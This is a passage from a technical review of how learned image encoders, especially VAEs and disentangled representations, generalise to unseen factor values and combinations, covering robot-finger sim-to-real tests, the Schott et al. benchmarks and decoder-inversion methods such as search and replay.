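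Some of the unseen hues were harder than others. They lie at 30°, 60°, 90° and 240° on the colour wheel. The one at 240° is a blue with training hues 30° away on both sides. The other three form one wide gap between red and green. Yellow is in the middle of this gap, 60° from the nearest training hue, and errors were especially common on yellow cubes. OOD2-A averages over all four hues, so its score probably understates the error for hues in the gap.

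The redrawn colours are weak evidence of what the encoder did, as the first section explained. *Can VAEs Generate Novel Examples?* (Bozkurt, 2018) gives a theoretical reason, which is that a decoder of unlimited capacity that fits its training data optimally can output only weighted averages of training images. In experiments, reconstructions from VAEs with longer codes closely matched the nearest training examples, even for classes absent from training. The robot decoders were more flexible and could combine familiar values in impossible ways, though they did not draw new hues. When Dittadi and colleagues varied one code dimension at a time in highly disentangled models, the fingertip passed through the cube or the floor, which it never does in a training image.

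The wrong rotations are better evidence against the encoder, because the decoder had learned to draw every rotation. They are still not conclusive, because a strange value in the hue dimension might also make the decoder draw the wrong rotation. The transfer scores avoid this problem because the predictors work directly from the codes.

In *Zero-Shot Visual Generalization in Robot Manipulation*, Batra and Sukhatme (2025) deliberately replace any unfamiliar value in the code with a blend of the values learned for that dimension in training, dominated by the closest ones. An object of an unseen colour then gets the code of a familiar colour before the robot acts. They report that this makes robot policies more robust to changes in colour and lighting. But the method depends on a new colour affecting mainly the colour dimension. If the colour also moves the rotation dimension from 20° to 60°,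 the replacement step won't correct the error, because 60° is a familiar value.

### The effect of input noise

Half of the encoders were trained on images with two kinds of noise added. The first was an independent random value for each colour channel of each pixel. The second was an 8×8 grid of grey noise, with five times the standard deviation, smoothly enlarged to cover the image. This produced soft patches of light and dark, which Dittadi and colleagues designed by eye to imitate the uneven lighting in the real photographs.

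Encoders trained with this noise had significantly lower transfer scores than the others in both OOD2 tests, and about the same scores in the OOD1 tests. This is what we would expect if noise makes the encoder more accurate on unfamiliar images, since OOD1 has no such images. The noise also improved the reconstructions. Models trained with it still redrew cubes of unseen colours in training colours, but they reproduced the other factors fairly well.

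Accuracy differed widely between factors. With noise-trained encoders, the mean error for the cube's position in the photographs was below 5% of the 22-centimetre range on each axis, or about one centimetre, even though the predictors had trained only on simulated images. A robot needs its camera most for the cube's position, because sensors in its joints measure the joint angles directly.

This is the best-controlled result in the study. Every configuration with noise has an otherwise identical counterpart without it, so differences in β, code length or supervision cannot explain the improvement.

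The noise resembles real lighting, which makes the OOD2-B result harder to interpret. The designers had looked at the real images before choosing the noise, so the training data already contained a rough imitation of the test conditions. This resemblance does not explain why noise also helped with the unseen hues in OOD2-A. The grey patches add the same amount to the red, green and blue channels, which changes a pixel's brightness but not its hue, and the fine-grained noise is too weak to turn a red cube yellow.

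It is less clear which part of the noise was responsible. *Robust VAEs via Generating Process of Noise Augmented Data* (2024) trained a VAE on ordinary images together with copies that had independent Gaussian noise added. This did not significantly improve classification accuracy in its robustness tests compared with training on the ordinary images alone. That noise resembles the fine-grained part of the robot study's noise, so the smooth patches may have produced most of the effect. The robot study cannot confirm this because it switched both parts on or off together.

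### Other explanations for the weaker link

Besides the state of the encoder, the OOD1 and OOD2 tests also differ in how many hues the predictors trained on, which was one or four for OOD1 and all eight for OOD2. A predictor trained on eight hues has had to learn to ignore hue, even when the code mixes it with other factors. Disentanglement then helps less, so its link to generalisation could weaken even if the encoder handled new hues perfectly. A cleaner design would train each predictor on four hues, then test it on the other four that the encoder trained on and on hues new to the encoder. Träuble and colleagues later did this with robot policies trained on some of the same encoders.

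The OOD2 predictors had more varied training data than the OOD1 predictors, so a narrower choice of training colours cannot explain a larger error in OOD2-A than in the OOD1 tests.

The link between disentanglement and low error is also a correlation across models that differ in other ways. The highly disentangled encoders all had weak supervision. When a weakly supervised encoder was not fully disentangled, it was usually because the β penalty was so strong that the code had lost the cube's rotation. Such an encoder predicts rotation poorly on any images, including familiar ones. Disentanglement scores also correlated strongly with the accuracy of boosted trees on ordinary test images. Part of the OOD1 result may therefore reflect how much information the code contains rather than how well it separates the factors.

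Measuring how much each encoder's error rises from familiar to unfamiliar data would partly separate these explanations. *GDLAM* (2026) reports this comparison for latent action models, which compress the action in a robot video into a short code. A model whose code has four separate blocks had the lowest error on familiar data and the smallest increase in error on unfamiliar data. This suggests a benefit beyond ordinary accuracy, but the study compares a handful of different model designs, so it does not isolate the effect of disentanglement.

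The step from simulation to reality was also fairly small. Dapueto, Noceti and Odone (2024) point out in *Transferring disentangled representations* that the simulated images imitate the real set-up in every detail. The one-centimetre error might not hold for a cruder simulator.

### Later work on transfer from synthetic to real images

Dapueto and colleagues examined larger gaps between synthetic and real images by training weakly supervised VAEs on synthetic images and applying them to photographs of real objects. Unlike in OOD2-B, they then trained new classifiers on labelled codes from the photographs. Their results therefore show what information the codes still contain, not how well a predictor trained on codes from the synthetic images would perform.

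In one experiment, an encoder trained on flat coloured shapes was given photographs of 100 objects on a turntable. Classifiers using its code identified the object 23% of the time, against 1% for guessing, and its size 39% of the time, against 11%. They did no better than guessing on the angle of the turntable, because the flat shapes had never rotated in depth. When the classifiers could use only the single best code dimension for each factor, accuracy fell to 13% for the object but only to 33% for size. Information about size was therefore still largely concentrated in one dimension, while information about the object's identity had spread across the code. Dapueto and colleagues found the same tendency in most of their transfers to photographs: the code kept much of the information about the factors but separated them less well.

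Fine-tuning the encoder on unlabelled photographs raised object accuracy to 44%. Dapueto and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning almost always helps and never does harm, although in their own results disentanglement scores often fell slightly after fine-tuning on photographs of household objects. Fine-tuning also changes the problem, because real images are no longer fully out of distribution for an encoder that has seen some. Engineers who have some real images may prefer this to an unchanged encoder. *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation* (2026) fine-tunes its encoder on real images and, because it has few of them, adds altered copies.

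Poor separation on real data can have causes other than the transfer. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) tested several methods for recovering underlying factors from measurements of an optical experiment whose control settings were known. None recovered the settings consistently, and most also failed on a simpler synthetic version. The near-perfect disentanglement of the robot images may be unusual.

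In a follow-up, *Disentangled representations of microscopy images*, the Genoa group (Dapueto, Pastore and colleagues, 2025) again trained a VAE on simple synthetic shapes and transferred its encoder to microscope images of plankton, yeast and human cells. This time they compared a VAE that received raw images with one that received features from DINO, a large network already trained on ordinary photographs without labels. The table gives the accuracy of a small neural network that classified the cells or organisms from the resulting codes. The last column gives its accuracy when it received the DINO features directly.

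| Images | Raw input | Raw input, fine-tuned | DINO input | DINO input, fine-tuned | DINO features alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plankton, 10 classes | 71.9% | 75.5% | 77.5% | 94.6% | 99.5% |
| Plankton, 15 classes | 48.2% | 49.3% | 52.0% | 63.2% | 97.2% |
| Yeast vacuoles | 59.9% | 62.8% | 85.1% | 90.0% | 97.5% |
| Human cervical cells | 51.3% | 55.7% | 63.3% | 73.0% | 95.0% |

The pretrained features helped on every dataset, especially after fine-tuning. But passing them through the VAE, which compresses 768 numbers into 10, always lowered accuracy, and on the harder plankton set it did so by 34 percentage points even after fine-tuning. In return, the compressed code is easier for people to interpret. On the synthetic shapes, disentanglement also survived fine-tuning better with DINO features than with raw images. The microscope images have no factor labels, so it wasn't possible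 to measure how well the codes separate factors there.

The group also ran a small test in which they removed the plankton species *Arcella vulgaris* from the fine-tuning and classification data, so that it was new to both the VAE and the classifier. When they then presented images of it, the classifier confidently identified it as another species, *Euplotes eurystomus*. The *Arcella* codes were close to the average *Euplotes* code in colour and size but far from it in shape and texture. The VAE had therefore encoded a difference that the classifier missed, and checking the distance between codes could have flagged the mistake.

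## Benchmarks with unseen factor values and unseen combinations

The robot-finger study shifted one factor, the cube's hue, and left it out of the score. It therefore could not measure how an encoder handles the new value itself. Schott and colleagues did measure this, and they also tested familiar values in new combinations. They trained more than 2,000 models, using 17 methods, on four sets of small images:

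- dSprites has black-and-white shapes that vary in size, orientation and position.
- Shapes3D has rendered objects in a coloured room.
- MPI3D has photographs of objects on the end of a robot arm.
- CelebGlow has faces drawn by a generative network, with graded smiles, hair colour and age.

Each dataset contains every combination of its factor values, so a researcher can remove any group of combinations from training and use those images for testing.

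Four of the methods, a β-VAE and three weakly supervised methods, first train an encoder to produce a ten-dimensional code, then freeze it and train a small network to predict the factors from the code. Ten others train a single network from scratch to predict the factors from the image. The last three fine-tune a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In the first four methods, the encoder and predictor train on the same region of factor values, so a test image from outside that region is new to both. Schott and colleagues therefore liken this set-up to OOD2.

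### The four splits and the score

Every split uses about 30% of the images for training and the rest for testing. The random split is the ordinary in-distribution test. The interpolation split removes values from training at intervals within a factor's range, and the extrapolation split removes all values above a threshold. The composition split keeps every value in training but leaves out many combinations.

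These gaps are large. For extrapolation on dSprites, Schott and colleagues removed the top two of six sizes, the last eight of 40 orientations and the last seven of 32 positions on each axis. The share of images left for training is

$$\tfrac{4}{6}\times\tfrac{32}{40}\times\tfrac{25}{32}\times\tfrac{25}{32}\approx 0.33,$$

and many test images have several new values at once. The composition split is also harsher than its name suggests. On MPI3D, the robot arm has two axes with 40 positions each. In every training image, at least one axis is in its first six positions, while in every test image both are beyond them.

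The score for factor $j$ is

$$R_j^2 = 1-\frac{\mathrm{MSE}_j}{\sigma_j^2},$$

where $\mathrm{MSE}_j$ is the mean squared error on the test images and $\sigma_j^2$ is the factor's variance over the whole dataset. Perfect predictions score 1. On a random split, always predicting the factor's average scores about 0, and larger errors give negative scores.

This score penalises errors more heavily on factors with few values. MPI3D has three camera heights, and the extrapolation split removes the highest. If a model reports the middle height for all those images, its squared error is 1 and the variance of the three heights is 2/3, so it scores −0.5 even though it has picked the nearest value in its training data. On an arm axis, where the split removes the last four of 40 positions, reporting the nearest training value would score 0.94. A low average over all factors can therefore include some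 fairly accurate predictions.

### Accuracy on the shifted splits

The table gives the average $R^2$ for four of the methods on two of the datasets.

| Images | Model | Random | Composition | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | β-VAE | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.34 |
| Shapes3D | Small convolutional network | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| Shapes3D | ResNet-50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
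| Shapes3D | ResNet-50, pretrained | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.46 |
| MPI3D | β-VAE | 0.79 | −0.06 | 0.11 | −0.10 |
| MPI3D | Small convolutional network | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| MPI3D | ResNet-50 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| MPI3D | ResNet-50, pretrained | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.54 |

No method did well on all the shifted splits. On MPI3D, even networks with an almost perfect score on the random split lost most of their accuracy. On Shapes3D, most models handled new combinations and in-between values but still failed to extrapolate. Schott and colleagues suggest that Shapes3D is easier because the floor, the walls and the object always occupy roughly the same part of the image. A network can read the floor colour from a fixed spot, whereas in MPI3D it must first find the arm.

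They conclude that performance falls whatever the architecture, which is true of the benchmark as a whole, but architecture mattered a great deal on some splits. In a version of dSprites without ambiguous rotations, the small convolutional network scored 0.53 on new combinations, while a similar network that also receives each pixel's coordinates scored 0.99. On MPI3D, the extra coordinates gave no clear benefit.

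Pretraining raised ResNet-50's extrapolation score on the MPI3D photographs from 0.22 to 0.54 but did not improve its score on rendered images of the same scenes. Most other models had similar results on the photographs and the renderings. Schott and colleagues therefore attribute the difficulty of MPI3D to the complexity of its scenes, which include rotation in depth and hidden parts, rather than to its use of real photographs.

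### How the predictions go wrong

To study the errors, Schott and colleagues took test images in which only one factor was out of range. For a true value $y$, a prediction $\hat{y}$ and a mean value $\bar{y}$ in training, they computed the ratio

$$r = \frac{|\hat{y}-\bar{y}|}{|y-\bar{y}|}.$$

The ratio $r$ is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a prediction equal to the training mean. Suppose the training objects have sizes 0 to 5, with a mean of 2.5, and the test object has size 7. A prediction of 5 gives $r = (5 - 2.5)/(7 - 2.5) \approx 0.56$. When models extrapolated, most ratios were between 0 and 1, so most predictions fell between the training mean and the true value.

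Schott and colleagues describe this as regression towards the mean. The ratio alone does not establish that, because a model that never predicts above the largest training value would also score below 1. But on three of the four datasets, the predictions also correlated negatively with the true values, at −0.48 or below. A fixed ceiling would produce no correlation, so the predictions do seem to be pulled back towards the middle. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that outputs drift towards a constant on unfamiliar images.

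On the same three datasets, the predictions of different models correlated at 0.57 or more. The models tend to make the same mistakes, so comparing their predictions would reveal few of those mistakes.

When one factor was out of range, models predicted the others much better than that one, and almost as accurately as on a random split, though the scores varied more between models. The transfer score of Dittadi and colleagues also measures accuracy on the factors that stay in range, so this result may help explain why their predictors could locate the cube in real photographs to within about a centimetre. One exception is the camera height in MPI3D. A new height moves everything else in the image, and it greatly affected overall accuracy.

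The distinction between shifted and unshifted factors may also explain why two studies disagree about noise. Dittadi and colleagues found that adding noise to the training images helped under OOD2. Schott and colleagues trained convolutional networks on images with added noise, blur, small distortions and erased patches, and found no significant improvement in average extrapolation. Noise may help with the factors that did not shift, but it does not train a network to measure a size larger than any it has seen, and Schott and colleagues' $R^2$ score includes that size.

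### Replacing the code with the true factors

To find out which half of the two-part models failed, Schott and colleagues trained the same kind of predictor on the true factor values instead of the learned code. They also tried reversing the sign of every value, because some weakly supervised methods guarantee the right factors only up to their order and sign. The test $R^2$ was at least 0.99 on every split of the three datasets they tried, whereas the β-VAE's codes had given −0.10 for extrapolation on MPI3D. The predictor can therefore extrapolate from an ideal code, so the failure comes from the codes the encoders learned.

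However, the test only requires the predictor to copy each number or reverse its sign. ReLU networks extrapolate straight lines well but curves badly, so if an encoder always output the square of an object's size, the predictor would probably misjudge large objects even though the code contained the information needed to work out their size. Schott and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not cover codes that transform the factors nonlinearly or mix them. The test shows that the learned codes were not ideal outside the training range, but not that they had lost the information.

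Among the two-part models, those with more disentangled codes tended to score higher (correlation 0.63). Overall, though, the two-part models did worse on the shifted splits than networks trained directly on the labels.

### Unseen combinations in the decoder and the encoder

In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) tested whether VAEs can reconstruct images with unseen combinations of factors. In the easiest test, they divided the factor space of dSprites into 243 cells and removed one from the training data, which contained small ellipses in the bottom right corner within a certain range of rotations. In a harder test, they removed every image with a square in the right half but kept squares on the left and other shapes on the right.

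All the models passed the easy test and failed the hard one. Given a square on the right, the more disentangled models drew the most similar shape they had been trained on at that position, and the more entangled ones drew a blob. Montero and colleagues then removed the encoder and trained a decoder on the true factor values. Its error was lower, but it still could not draw squares on the right. The decoder alone could therefore cause the failure, but the experiment did not show whether the encoder failed as well.

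*Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* bypasses the decoder. The experimenters removed one combination of shape and size, trained an encoder on the remaining images, and then trained a small network to classify shape and size from the codes. They rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0, and set anything worse than guessing to 0 as well. These are the results for the β-VAE:

| Images | Shape, new combinations | Shape, random split | Size, new combinations | Size, random split |
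|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0% | 82% | 62% | 66% |
| Shapes3D | 33% | 96% | 68% | 97% |
| MPI3D | 89% | 91% | 4% | 77% |

On dSprites and MPI3D, nearly all the loss in accuracy was on one factor, while the other stayed almost as accurate as usual. The classifier rarely got both factors right on any of the three datasets. Labels did not prevent the problem, since a fully supervised method that scored at least 95% on every random split scored below 1% on five of the six tests with new combinations and 23% on the sixth.

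These scores depend on the classifier as well as the encoder, because the classifier also trained without the missing combination. If the training data has no small squares, the classifier can learn that a small object is never a square. The experimenters checked for this with a linear classifier, which should be unable to learn such a rule, and it usually did worse. But linear classifiers also did much worse on familiar images, so the check is weak. A better test would be to retrain the classifier with labelled examples of the missing combination and see whether the code still contains the information needed to classify them.

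In *Lost in Latent Space* (2022), Montero, Bowers and colleagues trained models that disentangled familiar images almost perfectly, found the code dimension that matched each factor, and plotted the codes of unseen combinations. On dSprites and Shapes3D, these codes had moved into regions that belonged to familiar images. This is the deceptive kind of OOD2, in which a wrong code looks normal. On MPI3D, the codes were more scattered but had moved less.

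Two further experiments ruled out the decoder as the cause. In the first, the team dropped the decoder and trained the encoder to output the true factors, and the codes of unseen combinations went wrong in much the same way. In the second, they trained a complete model on all the images, froze its decoder, and trained a new encoder with some combinations missing. Errors still occurred, and they had to come from the encoder because the decoder could already generate every combination.

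Some encoders fail less badly. Tonnaer tested ordinary VAEs alongside one whose code is meant to follow the symmetries of the data. Both types struggled in the harder tests, but the second type's encoder often gave unseen combinations sensible codes even when its decoder could not reconstruct them.

### Factors that affect the same pixels

The failures in *Lost in Latent Space* all involved an object's shape together with its position or colour. Shape and position jointly determine which pixels are white, so moving a square changes the same pixels as replacing it with an ellipse. Floor colour and wall colour affect separate pixels, and a network can learn each independently. When Montero and colleagues removed combinations of floor and wall colour from Shapes3D, the encoder put the unseen combinations in the right place in latent space and the decoder reconstructed them correctly. The same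 happened with combinations of object shape and background colour in MPI3D.

This helps explain the results of Schott and colleagues. In their composition split for Shapes3D, the missing combinations involve the three colours and the viewing angle, but not the object's shape, and most models scored close to 1. In their split for MPI3D, the missing combinations involve the arm's two axes, which together determine where the arm appears, and no model reached 0.5.

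In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) trained over 5,000 image classifiers, including recent architectures, on six datasets. They kept the amount of training data fixed and graded tests by how many factor values a test image is guaranteed to share with its closest training image. Accuracy usually rose with this number. Almost every model was perfect on familiar combinations, but none generalised properly to unseen factor values.

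The result for unseen values is less informative than it sounds. An ordinary classifier gets no positive examples of a colour that never occurs in training, so it learns never to choose that colour. Schott and colleagues instead trained models to predict a number, which at least allows them to predict a value beyond the training range.

Grading by shared values also ignores how far apart the remaining values are. In the composition split of Schott and colleagues, every test image differs from some training image in only one factor, so the split counts as easy by this measure. But on MPI3D that factor can differ by 34 positions along an axis of the arm. Camposampiero and colleagues recognise that the size and position of the gap also matter, and hold both fixed.

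Their paper also proposes a network designed to keep factors apart. It raises accuracy on new combinations by 23% over standard networks, with 16% more parameters. Training a separate network for each factor would increase the parameter count by 600%.

### When a correct code is not enough

The test with ideal codes might suggest that a good encoder would solve the problem. Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, give a counterexample. Their network receives two coordinates, $x$ and $y$, through separate inputs, and must draw a blurred dot at that point. Up to a constant, the brightness of pixel $(i,j)$ is

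$$e^{-(i-x)^2/2s^2}\; e^{-(j-y)^2/2s^2},$$

where $s$ is the width of the dot. This is the product of a stripe at $x$ and a stripe at $y$. The training data include every value of each coordinate but no dots in a square region at the centre.

When the team asked for a dot in that region, the network drew several dots elsewhere, some with the right $x$ and others with the right $y$. The picture was close to a sum of training images that shared one coordinate with the request, whereas the correct picture requires a product. The failure occurred with several encodings of the coordinates. Measurements inside the network showed that its layers gradually mixed the two coordinates, although they had entered separately.

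The experiment has no learned encoder, and the code is correct for every point, so it resembles OOD1. It also explains why an ideal code was enough for Schott and colleagues. Their predictor had to copy each factor to its own output, while a decoder has to combine factors that affect the same pixels. A robot policy may need to combine factors too, such as when the right movement depends on both the position and the rotation of a cube.

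Liang and colleagues found two remedies. The first converts each coordinate into an image-like pattern inside the network, with a penalty that keeps the patterns simple. The second adds images of single stripes to the training set. With dots alone, the number of training images needed for 90% accuracy grew roughly as $N^3$ for an image $N$ pixels wide. Adding stripes reduced this to growth in proportion to $N$. Both remedies require knowing the factors in advance, and Liang and colleagues have not yet tried them on realistic images.

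In *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization*, Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz (2026) change how the network combines factors. They represent each property as the product of two vectors, one for the type of property, such as colour, and one for its value, such as red. The network can then look up or replace one property at a time. Its error on unseen combinations was lower than that of a standard attention layer or a residual network, even when two factors interacted. But they supplied the factors by hand and tested only a single layer, so it is unknown whether the method would work with a learned encoder.

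### What the benchmarks say about natural images

Synthetic benchmarks control every factor, so they can show that a model gets a square's position right but its shape wrong, or that it underestimates the size of large objects. Ordinary photographs rarely allow this, because many properties change at once and most are unlabelled. Scores are similar on rendered and photographed MPI3D scenes, which suggests that using rendered images is not a serious weakness of these tests.

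A more serious limitation is that the experimenter decides what to leave out. A benchmark that removes 70% of the images in one block measures how well a model handles such a gap, but not how often a deployed system would encounter one. Even in photorealistic scenes, such as the animal scenes that Brady and colleagues use, a researcher chose the gaps.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, counted which nouns and adjectives occur together in LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images from the web. Most pairs never occurred, and plausible ones such as "melted apple" were rare or absent, so even very large datasets have many gaps. However, the count does not measure how often users need the missing combinations, some of which hardly exist in the world. It can also miss combinations that appear in an image but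 not in its caption, such as a tiny seat whose size the caption doesn't mention.

Their controlled experiments suggest which data would help. They trained networks on images labelled with two properties, such as colour and shape, and varied both the number of images and the number of combinations. More images of the same combinations did not improve accuracy on new ones, as the theory of underdetermined encoders would predict. More values and more combinations did. With enough variety, the code for a combination became close to the sum of one vector for each property. In such a code,

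$$u_{\text{red circle}} = u_{\text{red square}} - u_{\text{blue square}} + u_{\text{blue circle}},$$

so three familiar combinations determine the fourth. Uselis and colleagues prove that if the code has this form everywhere, training on two combinations for each value is enough for perfect accuracy on all the others. The proof assumes that the encoder already gives unseen combinations the right codes, which is where the encoders of Montero and colleagues failed.

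## Recovering representations of unseen scenes by inverting a decoder

In experiments by Montero and colleagues, encoders gave wrong codes to unseen combinations even when the decoder could generate them correctly. Brady and colleagues therefore propose relying on the decoder for such images. Their system learns how scenes produce images, then starts from the encoder's output and searches for the code that the decoder turns into the unfamiliar image.

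They call this approach generative and call an encoder non-generative if it maps images to codes without inverting a decoder. By this definition, even a VAE's encoder is non-generative on unfamiliar images, because it learns to invert the decoder only on familiar ones.

### A generator with limited interaction

Brady and colleagues call each group of latent variables a slot. One slot might hold everything about the penguin and another everything about the desert. A generator $f$ turns the slots $z = (z_1, \dots, z_K)$ into an image $x = f(z)$. The aim is to recover the slots from the image, in any order and any units.

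Training data leave an arbitrary generator as undetermined on unseen scenes as they leave an encoder, so the theory assumes that the generator has the form

$$f(z) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} f^k(z_k) + \sum_{|\alpha| \le n} c_\alpha z^\alpha.$$

The first sum draws each slot separately and adds the results. The second lets slots interact through products of at most $n$ latent variables, each multiplied by a fixed image $c_\alpha$. If two generators of this form agree on the familiar combinations, they also agree on the unseen ones. Brady and colleagues know of no larger class with this property.

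With $n = 1$ there are no products, and the generator is additive. Its mixed second derivatives are then zero for any two different slots:

$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial z_k\, \partial z_l} = 0.$$

Changing the animal changes the image by the same amount whatever the background. An engineer can impose this rule on a decoder by building it as a sum of separate networks, one per slot, or by penalising mixed derivatives during training. The rule is the same for every code, and the engineer can also enforce it on unseen combinations, because their codes can be listed in advance by pairing familiar slot values.

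For example, suppose each of two slots holds one number, and the image has two pixels:

$$x_1 = z_1 + z_1^2 - z_2, \qquad x_2 = z_2 - z_1^2.$$

In every training scene at least one of the slots is 0. The scene $z = (1,1)$ is therefore new, but an additive decoder that has learned the familiar scenes must draw it correctly, because

$$f(1,1) = f(1,0) + f(0,1) - f(0,0) = (2,-1) + (-1,1) - (0,0) = (1,0).$$

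A decoder that adds $w z_1 z_2$ to one of the pixels would fit the training data equally well, since $z_1 z_2$ is always 0 there. But its mixed derivative is $w$, so the rule excludes it unless $w = 0$.

### Why the encoder is harder to constrain

The correct encoder for this generator is

$$z_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad z_2 = x_2 + (x_1 + x_2)^2.$$

Expanding the square gives the term $2x_1x_2$, so the encoder has to multiply pixels even though the generator never multiplies slots. Suppose a faulty encoder computes both slots correctly and then adds $w z_1 z_2$ to the second. It is right on all the training images but returns $1 + w$ instead of 1 for the new scene. We cannot exclude it by forbidding products of pixels, because that would also exclude the correct encoder. A different additive generator would need an encoder with different products.

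When an image has exactly as many pixel values as the scene has latent variables, as here, a rule linking the encoder's first and second derivatives holds for every image. But real images have far more pixel values than their scenes have latent variables, so the images of possible scenes form a thin, curved surface, called the data manifold, inside the much larger space of all pixel arrays.

Theorem 3.2 of Brady and colleagues applies when the number of pixel values is at least the cube of the number of latent variables. For any image, any choice of second derivatives and almost any choice of first derivatives, some generator in the assumed class has an inverse with exactly those derivatives at that image. We therefore cannot tell from an encoder's derivatives in pixel space whether it inverts a generator of the right kind.

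Along the data manifold, the encoder's derivatives must still satisfy a condition like the earlier one. The condition applies in the directions in which an image can change while remaining a possible scene, which make up the tangent space at that image. To impose it at images of a penguin in the desert, we would need to know how such images change as the penguin or the desert changes, but the training data contain no such images.

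The condition on dimensions is fairly strict. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the theorem covers scenes with at most 53 latent variables. Brady and colleagues expect the same result to hold under a weaker condition, based on counting equations and unknowns, which would allow about 550.

They also ask whether a network architecture could build in the right bias. For images with as many values as latent variables, they prove that a family of encoders can approximate any continuous function if it contains the inverses of all additive generators and is closed under addition. Such a family is too flexible to favour correct encoders. The result covers kernel methods and infinitely wide networks, but not ordinary networks of fixed size, which are not closed under addition. The theory therefore leaves open whether a trained encoder can still generalise, for instance because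 gradient descent favours the right solution.

### Searching for the code

Given a trained encoder $\hat g$ and decoder $\hat f$, search handles an unfamiliar image $x$ as follows:

1. The encoder gives a first guess, $\hat z = \hat g(x)$.
2. The decoder turns the guess into an image, and the program computes the squared error $\|x - \hat f(\hat z)\|^2$.
3. A gradient step changes $\hat z$ to reduce this error, while the decoder stays fixed.
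4. After several hundred repetitions of steps 2 and 3, the predictor receives the final code.

In the two-pixel example, the faulty encoder with $w = 0.5$ outputs the code $(1, 1.5)$ for the image $(1, 0)$. The decoder maps this code to $(0.5, 0.5)$, which doesn't match the image, so the error is detectable. Small gradient steps then lead to $(1, 1)$, because that is the only code at which the gradient is zero. This convergence isn't guaranteed for neural decoders, where a bad starting code can make the search slow or leave it at a wrong code.

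### Training the encoder on recombined scenes

Replay uses the decoder to produce the training images that the encoder lacks:

1. The encoder computes the slots of two familiar images, such as a penguin in the snow and a camel in the desert.
2. The program builds a new code $z'$ by taking each slot at random from one image or the other, which sometimes puts the penguin in the desert.
3. The decoder draws this new scene.
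4. The encoder trains to recover $z'$ from the drawing, while the decoder stays fixed.

Replay comes from Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*, who call its training objective the compositional consistency loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z'}\,\big\|\hat g(\hat f(z')) - z'\big\|^2.$$

Replay helps only if the decoder generates correct images of unseen combinations and those images resemble real ones. All the extra computation happens during training, so the trained encoder runs as fast as before.

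Wiedemer and colleagues proved that the encoder recovers the slots of every scene, whatever the combination of slot values, if the reconstruction and consistency losses both reach zero. The proof requires strong assumptions: each pixel depends on at most one slot, the decoder is additive, and the training scenes include every value of every slot and form a convex set.

The experiments testing the theory used images of two simple shapes that never overlap, on a black background. The training scenes covered only a diagonal strip of the possible combinations. An additive decoder rendered the unseen combinations correctly, but its encoder did not recover their slots until training included the consistency loss.

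They then modified Slot Attention, a widely used network that divides an image into slots. On familiar combinations, the recovered slots matched the true ones with an $R^2$ of 0.99 in every version. On unseen combinations, the standard model scored 0.81, and making the decoder additive raised this only to 0.83. Most of the improvement came from adding the consistency loss, which trains the encoder on recombined scenes and raised the score to 0.92. Removing a random step from the encoder brought it to 0.94.

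Random recombination can also produce nonsense, such as a scene with two backgrounds. *Unsupervised Decomposition and Recombination with Discriminator-Driven Diffusion Models* (2026) addresses this with a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell recombined images from ordinary ones, while the generator learns to make the two indistinguishable. According to the paper, too strong a constraint can reduce the variety of the results. That would be a serious problem for replay, which is meant to produce scenes unlike the training data.

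### Results on photorealistic animal scenes

Brady and colleagues tested both methods on PUG, a set of 43,520 computer-generated images with 32 kinds of animal, 10 backgrounds and 5 textures, such as grass or stone. They made three training-test splits, in which the test images contain new pairings of an animal with a background, a texture or another animal, respectively. The background split is the harshest, with 11,520 training images and 32,000 test images.

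Each encoder represents an image as three slots of 64 numbers each. A linear classifier, trained on familiar images, predicts the label of each slot, and an answer counts as correct only if all three labels (two animals and a background) are right. The table gives the accuracy on new pairings for encoders trained from scratch. They all scored at least 99.8% on familiar pairings.

| Encoder | Training | New animal and background | New animal and texture | New pair of animals |
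|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention | Labels | 0.002% | 53.2% | 98.0% |
| Transformer | Labels | 0.008% | 64.8% | 95.9% |
| Transformer | VAE, no labels | 7.9% | 56.3% | 99.9% |

A scene counts as correct only if both animals and the background are labelled correctly, so a model that identified both animals but always got the background wrong would score 0. A model that got each label right 43% of the time, independently of the others, would score about 8%. The low scores on new backgrounds therefore show that the encoders rarely got the whole scene right, but their codes may still have contained useful information.

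New pairs of animals caused little trouble because the animals never overlap, so each affects different pixels. Montero and colleagues found the same for floor and wall colours. Brady and colleagues point out that when every pixel depends on a single slot, the correct encoder also has a simpler structure, which ordinary networks may learn without help.

Replay raised the VAE's accuracy on new backgrounds from 7.9% to 83.4% without additional images, and adding search raised it further. A correct encoder is enough here because the classifier processes one slot at a time. If the encoder puts a familiar penguin and a familiar desert in separate slots, the classifier receives nothing new.

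Replay cannot help with new textures, because each slot holds both an animal and its texture, so swapping slots never gives an elephant another animal's texture. Search does not need to recombine anything, and it improved accuracy on new textures for every encoder tested. The theory does not predict this improvement, because it covers new combinations of slots but not new combinations within a slot.

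Brady and colleagues found that pretraining on large image collections also helped encoders without a decoder, which then did much better on new backgrounds and somewhat better on new textures. Generation is therefore not necessary for good accuracy on these tests, though it may reduce the amount of data required. An early version of the paper was titled *Generation Is Required for Data-Efficient Perception*; the published title rephrases this as a question.

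### What produced the improvement

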